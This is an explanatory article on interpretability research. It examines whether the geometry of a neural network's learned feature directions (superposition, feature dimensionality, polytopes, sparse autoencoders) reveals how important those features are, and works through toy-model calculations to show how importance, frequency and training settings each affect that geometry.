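# What the Geometry of Learned Representations Reveals About a Model's Priorities

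## Features, directions and what "importance" can mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a large language model, which predicts how a text continues, this list usually has thousands of entries. Just as two numbers give a point on a map and three give a point in a room, a list of four thousand numbers gives a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. This space is called the layer's activation space, and every text given to the model corresponds to a point in it.

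The points for texts that share a property tend to lie in the same direction, and some families of concepts lie on circles or curves. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, map this arrangement mostly to find out which concepts a model has. The arrangement might also show which concepts matter most to the model, if those are the ones it gives more room. Whether it does depends on how the arrangement comes about and on which of at least three senses of "matter" we use.

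### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is a question" or "this word is a month". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction in activation space. The activations are then a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The simple form of the linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features this way.

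For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, "month" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "capitalised" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Each direction is an arrow from the origin, with length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 by Pythagoras. A word with "month" at strength 2 and "capitalised" at strength 1 has the activations 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). A later layer can recover each strength by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of (2, 1) with "month" is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and with "capitalised" it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Both strengths are recovered exactly because the directions are at right angles. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point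 in opposite directions.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, early systems that give each word its own list of numbers, or vector. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and add the one for "woman", the result lies near "queen". It is less clear how far this generalises. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, that some do. The strong form has counterexamples, and the weak form is so loose that it is hard to see what could refute it. They propose stating the claim for one feature, in one layer of one model, on one set of data.

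Part of the dispute was over the word "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes it from "one-dimensional". He thinks the deeper property is that features add together and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more intense. A feature can behave this way and still need a plane instead of a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes examples in language models, which represent weekdays and months as circles.

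### More features than dimensions

A language model probably needs far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Representing features this way is called superposition. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. If three features are spaced 120 degrees apart, at A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), the dot product of any two is −0.5. When A alone is active at strength 1, the reading for B is therefore −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

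Negative interference is easy to remove. Many networks pass their readings through a function that turns every negative number into zero, and with A alone the readings then become 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. The readings are still wrong when features fire together. With A and B both at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5, half their true value. With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature fires.

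The harm from interference between two features depends on how often they fire together. If each feature fires on one input in twenty, independently of the others, a given pair fires together on one in four hundred. Sparse features, which rarely fire, can therefore share space with little interference. This makes it harder to infer importance from the geometry, because firing probability affects how much room a feature needs whether or not the feature is important.

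Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one with a dot product, to within a fixed error. So for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They also show that a model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. If their "cat" feature is written along (1, 0) and their "happy" feature along (0.6, 0.8), the two directions are only 53 degrees apart. A dot product with (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and a dot product with (0, 1.25) gives the reverse, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. Two feature directions that lie close together therefore don't prove interference, because it also depends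 on how later layers read them.

### Finding features and testing them

In a real model, researchers don't know the feature directions in advance and have to look for them in the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Keeping only the first two gives a flat picture of a cloud with thousands of dimensions. But spread depends on the data as well as on the model. A feature that is either off or on at strength 1, with an arrow of length 1, has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is its firing probability. That is 0.25 for a feature that fires half the time and about 0.01 for one that fires one time in a hundred, so PCA tends to rank the common feature far ahead of the rare one. PCA also returns no more directions than there are dimensions,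 all at right angles, so it separates features in superposition poorly.

To find features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training reduces a loss that adds the squared distance between the original and rewritten lists to a penalty for using many entries at once. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the dictionary to a language's vocabulary, which may be enormous even though any one situation needs only a few of its words. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate it. Very rare features may never get an entry. Olah, writing for Anthropic, describes an SAE with 13 million features, some of them for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude,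 the company's model, also had information about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections. He took this to suggest that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary held.

PCA and SAEs describe activations, whereas an intervention changes them. The experimenter edits the activations partway through a run and compares the output with that of an unedited run. The edit may delete a feature (ablation), copy in its value from a run on a different input (patching) or push the activations along its direction (steering). Lee and colleagues insist on this step because later layers may not use a feature that can be read off the activations. Redundancy can make interventions misleading. If two latents carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing, and *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models,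 favours steering for that reason. Steering, though, can push a model into states that ordinary text would not produce. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching one component can flip a decision even when no single deletion does.

### Training importance, causal importance and preference

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a feature's training importance is a weight that the experimenters choose. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by its weight, so an error on a feature with weight 1 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with weight 0.1. Ordinary language models are trained without such feature weights. Their basic training loss measures how badly they predict the next word, and a feature matters to the extent that it improves those predictions. Its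 importance then combines how often it fires with how much each error on it adds to the loss, two quantities that the experimenters set separately in the toy networks.

Causal importance is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the feature, and it always depends on which inputs are used and which aspect of the output is measured. Preference is what the model favours when it has to choose between outcomes.

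These kinds of importance can differ greatly, as an imaginary model shows. One of its features marks that a clause is about to end, so that a comma or full stop is likely. It fires on one word in twenty, and removing it raises the loss on those words by 0.5. Another feature marks that someone is about to mix two household cleaners that give off a poisonous gas. It fires on one word in a million, and removing it raises the loss on those words by 2. Training importance averages these effects over all text, so it is 0.025 per word for the punctuation feature and 0.000002 for the danger feature, which is 12,500 times less.

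Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathtub with those two products. Removing the danger feature turns the answer from a warning into a set of instructions, while removing the punctuation feature only drops a few commas. The danger feature therefore has almost all the causal importance on that question, but it has practically none on an ordinary page of text, because it is not active there.

Neither number measures what the model prefers. A model needs the danger feature both to warn at the right moment, if it favours outcomes in which nobody gets hurt, and to withhold the warning, if it favours the opposite. Models with these opposite preferences could store the feature along the same direction at the same length and differ only in how their later layers use it. Testing for a preference requires offering the model a choice between outcomes and checking that it picks the same one when the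 wording changes.

### Reasoning from a shape to its cause

Concluding from the geometry that a concept is important means reasoning from effect to cause. Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) examines the same kind of reasoning in brain research, where it is called reverse inference. Researchers see a brain region activate and conclude that a particular mental process is at work, but other processes may activate the same region. Likewise, a shape in activation space is evidence that a concept is important only to the extent that the shape would be less likely if the concept were unimportant.

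Poldrack measured how strongly activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, supports the common inference that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that concerned language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. This ratio, the Bayes factor, measures all the evidence that the activity provides. Someone who starts with even odds that a task involves language would end at 2.3 to 1, a probability of 69%.

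If a long feature vector were evidence of importance at the same rates as the active region is evidence of language, the same calculation would apply. When one feature in ten is important to begin with, a long vector raises the odds that a feature is important from 1:9 to 2.3:9. That doubles the probability from 10% to about 20%, so the feature is still probably unimportant.

Estimating the two rates is hard because it requires features whose importance is already known from another source. In a toy network the experimenter sets the importance, but in a language model researchers have to infer it from interventions or behaviour. They also have to know how often the trace appears without the cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a dead fish in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs of people, gives an example. It describes running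 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the activations could still tell positive from negative reviews with some success.

Importance could affect the geometry in several ways. The most obvious is length, since a network might represent important features with longer arrows so that noise disturbs them less. Another is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues define this feature dimensionality as the squared length of the feature's arrow, divided by the sum of the squared dot products of every arrow (its own included) with the unit vector in the feature's direction. For each corner of the triangle A, B, C that gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. Important features might also be separated from their neighbours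 by wider angles. Importance could also affect shape, meaning either the polytope (the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon) whose corners are the feature directions, or the curve along which the values of a single concept lie. Finally, it could affect the number of latents that an SAE uses for a concept.

Each of these has rival explanations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a representation can be biased towards one feature over another by how complex the features are, the order in which they are learned, their position and how common they are.

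Some of the traces also depend on the choice of coordinates, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in detail in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. In the "month" and "capitalised" example, if we double the first entry of every activation and halve the weights with which the next layer reads that entry, the output stays the same for every input. But the arrows now have lengths of 1.44 and 1.71, and the angle between them has shrunk from 90 to 54 degrees. Rotating the space preserves lengths and angles, and stretching it uniformly preserves angles, but an uneven stretch like this one preserves neither. Whether such a change is possible in a real model depends on the layer and the part of the network. Where it is possible, the length or angle is specific to one trained copy of the model, and Yao and colleagues want evidence that it is consistent across several training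 runs before anyone reads more into it.

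## How a small model divides space among features

Training importance is easiest to study in a network where researchers set it in advance. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. Each number in the input stands for one feature, so the feature directions can be read directly from the columns of the network's table of weights.

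### Compressing a list and restoring it

Each input is a synthetic list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature fires with probability p, and when it does, its value is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is 0. In the basic experiments, the features fire independently of one another.

The network multiplies x by a table of weights W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The result, h = Wx, has m entries and is the sum of the feature directions Wᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength xᵢ.

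To restore feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. For all features at once, the restored list is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and ReLU is the usual name for the last step. The network therefore writes and reads each feature along the same direction. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why this is reasonable: if the directions all had length 1 and stood at right angles, Wᵀ would restore the input perfectly, so it should also do well when they nearly do. Language models have no such rule, which is one reason why they are harder to read.

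The bias supplies the average value of any feature the network doesn't store. That is the best available output, because the dot product contains no information about the feature. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference but also slightly lowers the correct readings.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over all features and many inputs. Here Iᵢ is the training importance that the experimenters gave feature i. The network never receives the importances as input, so they affect its weights only through the loss. If every importance were ten times larger, the loss would be ten times larger as well, but the best weights would stay the same. So at most the geometry can reveal how important features are relative to each other.

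A simpler version of the network, without the ReLU, shows how importance gets into the geometry. Its loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where |Wᵢ| is the length of feature i's arrow and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of storing features at less than full length. The second is the cost of interference, and each term in it carries the importance of the feature whose reading suffers. A high importance therefore pulls a feature's own arrow towards length 1 and also makes it expensive for other arrows to overlap with it.

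In this simpler version, storing more than m features never helps. The ReLU changes that because it removes negative interference without adding to the loss whenever a feature fires alone.

### Which features get a dimension

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. They set the importance of feature i to Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature was 70% as important as the one before. The fifth feature was about a quarter as important as the first, and the twentieth was about a thousandth as important.

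When every feature fired on every input, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and stored nothing about the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the network began to store more than five, at first in opposed pairs, where two arrows point in exactly opposite directions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones still had a dimension each. When features were very sparse, even the most important ones shared dimensions. A larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ, behaved similarly.

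Two numbers summarise what happened to each feature. One is the length of its arrow, which is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. In these networks, length tends to be near one of those two values rather than proportional to the feature's importance.

The other is the feature dimensionality from the previous section, which in symbols is

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

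where Ŵᵢ is the arrow of feature i rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each member of an opposed pair of equal arrows has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature that the network ignores counts as 0. The dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. They have to be read together with the lengths, though, because an arrow of length 0.01 with no neighbours also gets the full score of 1.

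When features are moderately sparse, the 20 features fall into three bands by these numbers: the most important have their own dimensions, the next group share dimensions, and the rest are absent. Someone who saw only the weights could recover a rough ranking of the features' importance. The ranking is coarser when features are dense, because there are only two bands, and when they are very sparse, because nearly all of them share dimensions.

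### Two features in one dimension

To find the boundaries between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and a single dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions with mostly sharp borders. The network ignores the second feature in one region, stores only the second feature in another, and stores both as an opposed pair in the third.

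The borders can be worked out by hand. With one dimension, each arrow is just a number, and there are three obvious ways to choose the two numbers:

- W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature and drops the second
- W = [0, 1], which stores the second and drops the first
- W = [1, −1], the opposed pair

Let I be the importance of the second feature. When a feature fires, its strength averages 1/2 and the square of its strength averages 1/3. Over all inputs, including those where the feature doesn't fire, the averages are p/2 and p/3. If the network drops the feature and outputs its mean, p/2, the average squared error is the variance, p/3 − p²/4. The network restores the other feature perfectly, so the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4) if it drops the second feature and p/3 − p²/4 if it drops the first.

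For the opposed pair with zero bias, h = x₁ − x₂. The readings for the first and second features are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. If only one feature fires, both readings are correct. If both fire, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5 and readings of 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.3. The chance that the smaller strength exceeds t is (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its average square is the integral of 2t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Both features fire with probability p², so the pair's expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

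The pair beats dropping the second feature when

p²(1 + I)/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4).

Multiplying both sides by 12/p gives 2p(1 + I) < I(4 − 3p), or p(2 + 5I) < 4I, and so

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

It beats dropping the first feature when p²(1 + I)/6 < p/3 − p²/4. The same multiplication gives 2p(1 + I) < 4 − 3p, and so

p < 4/(5 + 2I).

If the features are equally important, both conditions require p to be below 4/7, or about 0.57. More generally, for a fixed p, the pair wins when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p).

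| Firing probability | The pair wins if I is between | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 and 4.2 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 and 17.5 | 306 |
| 0.01 | 0.0051 and 197.5 | 39,000 |

When each feature fires on one input in ten, the arrows are +1 and −1 whether the second feature is a seventeenth or 17 times as important as the first. The geometry is therefore the same across a roughly 300-fold range of relative importance. This range widens as features get rarer, and rare features are the reason for superposition.

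The geometry limits how important a dropped feature can be, but the limit depends on p. If the network drops the second feature at p = 0.1, that feature's importance must be below 0.057. At p = 0.5, the network drops the second feature whenever its importance is below 0.67, so the same arrows, 1 and 0, could belong to a second feature two thirds as important as the first.

The distribution of strengths also affects whether two features form a pair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar case where each feature is either off or on at strength 1. It finds that if the features are equally important and the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, storing both as a pair beats dropping one when p is below 1/2. If the network outputs the mean instead, as above, the limit falls to 1/3. At p = 0.1, on/off features of unequal importance form a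 pair only if I is between 0.125 and 8, a 64-fold range instead of a 300-fold one.

This calculation compares only three candidates, and the best weights can differ from all of them. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found that the best weights are often close to one of the three candidates but shift smoothly as sparsity changes. He also found that when both features are important and fire often, the best solution can be one that the candidates miss, in which both arrows are about 0.71 long and point the same way. The network then stores a blend of the two features and can't distinguish them.

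Because of the shifts, the pair's geometry depends slightly on importance. Changing one arrow's length by a small amount ε adds loss proportional to pε² on inputs where that feature fires alone, and can remove loss proportional to p²ε on inputs where both fire. The best ε is therefore roughly proportional to p. At p = 0.1, if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, its best length is between 5% and 10% below 1. This is a small change in length for a tenfold difference in importance, and its size also depends on how often the other feature fires.

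### Space as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these patterns as the solution to the problem of dividing a limited number of dimensions among features. They call a feature's share of a dimension its capacity. Shi and colleagues point out that capacity equals feature dimensionality, since multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by |Wᵢ|² gives the capacity formula.

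A network's total capacity is its number of dimensions, and each feature can receive between 0 and 1 dimension. If moving a little capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss, the division isn't optimal. In the optimal division, therefore, extra capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature with a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss faster than λ, and gets none if even the first bit would reduce it more slowly than λ. As a result, many features end up with exactly 0 or 1 dimension.

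Whether features share space depends on how much a feature gains from each additional bit of it. If these gains shrink as the feature gets more space, it is best to spread space among features, but if they grow, it is best to give some features all the space they can use and others none. Scherlis and colleagues found that the gains shrink for sparse features and grow for dense ones.

They solved the problem completely for a network of their own, which has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Here a feature's importance is its coefficient vᵢ in the correct answer instead of a weight in the loss. The best capacity is

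Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. The number k, called the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of a feature's value once its variance has been scaled to 1, and it rises as features get rarer. If strengths are spread evenly on both sides of zero, k = 1.8/p. The formula applies when k is above 3, which for these strengths means that p is below 0.6. Otherwise every feature gets a whole dimension or none.

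For example, take four features with importances 20, 8, 7 and 4, two dimensions, and k = 5, which corresponds to p = 0.36. The formula becomes Cᵢ = 2vᵢ/λ − 1, and λ = 10 makes the shares add up to two. The features get shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In this network the shares follow importance, at least between the cut-offs. Someone who knew k and λ could work back from 0.6 and 0.4 to 8 and 7, but they couldn't recover the 20, because any importance of 10 or more gives a share of 1.

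If the same four features fire on only one input in ten, k rises to 18 and λ to about 15.4. The shares become 1, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.16. The last feature, which had no space before, now gets about a sixth of a dimension, although its importance hasn't changed.

Scherlis and colleagues also mapped the network of Elhage and colleagues, where the shares are much less informative. Over a large region, a feature's capacity is "stuck" close to 1/2, the value for each feature in an opposed pair. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen with six features in five dimensions, so the importance a feature needs to get a whole dimension also depends on the amount of competition.

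The two networks differ because of how their features group together. In both, the features fall into blocks that don't interfere with each other. The sum-of-squares network puts all the features that share space into one large block, where the space can be divided in any proportion. The network of Elhage and colleagues tends to form many small blocks, some with regular shapes, and the shares in each block have to add up to a whole number of dimensions. For example, two features in a one-dimensional block have to split that dimension between them. Small blocks also let the lengths of the arrows vary more freely to reduce the loss.

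Inside a block that uses its space fully, a feature's squared length is proportional to its share. The same link appears in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a later theory of these networks. If a feature has both a longer arrow and a larger share than the others in its block, the two together therefore count as only one piece of evidence that it is important.

### Importance or frequency

All features in the experiments so far had the same firing probability, but real features fire at different rates. Dropping a rare feature adds about Ip/3 to the loss, so dropping a feature of importance 1 that fires on 1% of inputs adds about as much as dropping one of importance 0.1 that fires on 10%. Whether a network stores a feature therefore depends on roughly the product of its importance and firing probability, and we can't tell from the geometry alone which factor was large.

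Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of frequency with five equally important features in two dimensions, each firing on 5% of inputs. The network arranged the five arrows in a regular pentagon. When they made one feature fire more often, the other arrows moved away from it, and when they made it fire less often, the others moved closer. When it fired at less than about 40% of the others' rate, the best solution was to drop it and store the other four as two opposed pairs. A researcher who didn't know the firing probabilities could easily have mistaken the feature with more room for an important one and the missing feature for an unimportant one. Networks also didn't switch easily between the two arrangements during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. A network trained only once might show an arrangement that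 isn't the best for its data.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied importance and frequency together, also with five features in two dimensions. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they got their own dimensions. When the most important features were the rarest, no feature ever did. The importance ranking was the same in both cases, so reversing the frequencies was enough to remove dedicated dimensions, the clearest sign of importance in these networks.

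Jain also gave the features equal importance but different frequencies, and the network dropped the most frequent ones. This surprised him, since frequent features add more to the loss. One reader suggested that frequent features take up too much room, and another suggested that the bias might be predicting features that are nearly always present.

A small calculation supports both suggestions. Suppose that three equally important features, with firing probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, compete for one dimension. Dropping the frequent one costs 0.9/3 − 0.81/4 = 0.0975, and dropping either of the others costs 0.0775. The difference is small because a feature that is nearly always present varies less than its frequency suggests, and the bias takes care of its average. An opposed pair of equally important features costs a third of the product of their firing probabilities. The main options are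 then:

- store only the frequent feature: 0.0775 + 0.0775 = 0.155
- pair it with one of the rarer features: 0.09 + 0.0775 = 0.1675
- drop it and pair the two rarer features: 0.0975 + 0.03 = 0.1275

The last option has the lowest loss, so the model drops the most frequent feature. But if all three features fire ten times less often, at rates of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03, the model drops one of the rarer features instead. Dropping the frequent feature and pairing the other two now gives a loss of about 0.028, while pairing the frequent feature with one of the others gives about 0.011. So a feature may be missing because it is rare or because it is common, depending on how sparse the data are overall.

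Larger experiments with sparse features agree with the second half of this calculation. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained networks of the same kind with 10,000 equally important features whose frequencies fell gradually from the most common to the rarest. As the number of dimensions grew, the networks stored the frequent features first and gave them larger shares. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, also found that networks store frequent features first. They say frequency reflects a feature's relative importance, although their loss gives every feature the same weight, so the meaning of "important" may differ between papers.

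The two papers disagree about how an arrow's length relates to its feature's frequency. Guo and colleagues found that frequent features had slightly shorter arrows in their networks. They argue that a frequent feature has more room, so it receives less interference and needs a less negative bias, and its arrow can be shorter and still make up for what the bias subtracts. Liu and colleagues found that the most frequent features had arrows longer than 1, while the rarer ones mostly had arrows a little shorter than 1. This may be partly because their modified training procedure pushes every arrow towards length 1. A longer arrow therefore doesn't reliably indicate a more frequent feature, let alone a more important one.

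Text is more complicated because words differ in how often they occur and in which other words they occur with. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) tested a network that had learned to store words in 800 dimensions. A linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but the other 4,073 needed the ReLU to filter out interference. Frequent and rare words can therefore differ in how the network stores them as well as in how much space they get.

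A network can store some features and leave out others even when all are equally important. Guo and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 equally important features that were equally likely to fire, with about 50 active at a time. When there were too few dimensions, the features still split into two groups, one with arrows of ordinary length and one with arrows of almost zero length. The data did not distinguish the groups, so the random starting weights and training noise must have determined which features the network kept.

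The training procedure can also move the threshold. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, while leaving the data and the loss unchanged. Networks trained with strong weight decay stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions. When the weight decay was negative, so that it lengthened short arrows, the networks stored nearly all of the 1,000 features, even with only 10 to 100 dimensions.

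## What polytopes do and do not record

In most of the networks described so far, features differed in importance or frequency. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks in which all features were equally important, fired equally often and fired independently of one another, a case they call uniform superposition. The feature directions formed pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Something other than high importance caused this regularity.

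### Points on a sphere

Suppose that features are so sparse that they hardly ever fire together. With five features that each fire on 5% of inputs, for example, 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. Suppose also that every stored feature has an arrow of length 1 and a bias of zero. When one feature fires alone, its own reading is correct, and the only errors are in the readings of the others. The loss is then proportional to the sum of

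ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

over all pairs of stored features. Two arrows less than 90 degrees apart add to this sum, and they add more as the angle between them shrinks. Arrows 90 degrees or more apart add nothing, because the ReLU removes negative readings.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that this resembles the Thomson problem, the problem of how mutually repelling electric charges settle on the surface of a sphere. Three charges form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. The tips of the arrows behave like charges that stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can all be at least 90 degrees from one another, and m opposed pairs reach that number. A plane therefore fits four arrows without harmful overlap, but not five.

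Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out what happens in a plane when there are more than four, for data in which exactly one feature fires at a time. They calculated the arrow lengths and biases for several regular polygons:

| Shape | Share of a dimension | Arrow length | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
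| Pentagon | 2/5 | 1.17 | −0.28 |
| Hexagon | 1/3 | 1.32 | −0.62 |

In the pentagon, a neighbour that fires at strength 1 adds 1.17² × cos 72° = 0.42 to a feature's reading, and the bias cuts this error to 0.14. The bias also lowers the correct readings, so the arrows must be longer to compensate. All the features in the table are equally important, but their arrows get longer as the plane gets more crowded.

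### Preferred fractions

In their main experiment on uniform superposition, Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 features into 30 dimensions and varied the firing probability. They summed the squared arrow lengths to get roughly the number of stored features, then divided the number of dimensions by that sum. The result, the average number of dimensions per stored feature, tended to stick at 1 and, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features in 30 opposed pairs and leaves out the other 340, although all 400 are equally important.

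The dimensionalities of individual features also clustered at a few values: 3/4 for features arranged in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposed pair, 2/5 for a pentagon, 3/8 for a square antiprism and 0 for features the network didn't store.

The pentagon's 2/5 follows from its angles. If the arrows have length 1, each has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more at 144 degrees. The dot products are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. Including the arrow's own 1, the squares add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and 1/2.5 = 2/5. Lengthening all five arrows by the same factor doesn't change the result. Symmetry gives the same answer more quickly, since five equal features share two dimensions. Similarly, each of a tetrahedron's four corners gets 3/4 of a dimension, and each of an antiprism's eight corners gets 3/8.

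Equal features don't always get equal shares of the available dimensions, though. The solution of the Thomson problem for five charges is a triangular bipyramid, which has a triangle around the equator and one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2 of a dimension per feature, but no cluster at 3/5, the share each feature would get if five split three dimensions evenly. There are two values because the bipyramid is made up of a triangle in a plane and an opposed pair at right angles to it. Features in different groups can't interfere with each other, which limits the damage when several are active at once. But a feature in the triangle gets a third more space than an equal feature in the pair.

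These shapes may be partly specific to this network. Elhage and colleagues say some of the structure seems "too elegant to be true", and the sum-of-squares network of Scherlis and colleagues doesn't form small polytopes. Even within this network, a regular polygon is evidence only that the loss weights its features about equally. Five vital features would form the same pentagon as five trivial ones, because only relative importance affects the weights. An opposed pair is weak evidence even of equal weighting, since rare features can form a pair when one is a hundred times as important as the other.

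### Reading a distorted pentagon backwards

An irregular shape might be more informative. In the pentagon experiment from the previous section, the other arrows moved away from a feature that fired more often and toward one that fired less often. Could someone who saw only the distorted pentagon tell which feature was more important?

The simplified loss shows why this is difficult. If features fire one at a time, the overlap between features i and j harms feature i when j fires and harms feature j when i fires. With firing probabilities p and importances I, and with biases still at zero, the pair adds

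(pⱼIᵢ + pᵢIⱼ) · ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² / 3

to the loss. Each feature also adds pᵢIᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)²/3 if its arrow has the wrong length. Now take five identical features, with p and I measured in units that make them all 1, and triple the frequency of one feature. The weight on its overlap with each other feature rises from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1, and the weight on its own length rises from 1 to 3. Tripling its importance instead changes these weights to 1 + 3 and 3. The two losses are identical, so they have the same best arrows, and no measurement of the arrows can show which change caused the distortion.

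The biases could help to distinguish a more important feature from a more frequent one. Tripling a feature's importance triples the weight of every error in its reading, so its best bias stays the same if the arrows are fixed. Tripling its frequency increases the loss from lowering its correct readings, so its own bias moves towards zero, while the other features need more negative biases because they receive more interference from it. This fits the networks of Guo and colleagues, where frequent features had less negative biases. In a language model, however, features have no biases of their own to compare.

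The rarer feature dropped out of the pentagon abruptly, when it fired about 40% as often as the others. At that point, the pentagon's loss rises above that of two opposed pairs, so the feature's arrow doesn't shrink in proportion to its frequency.

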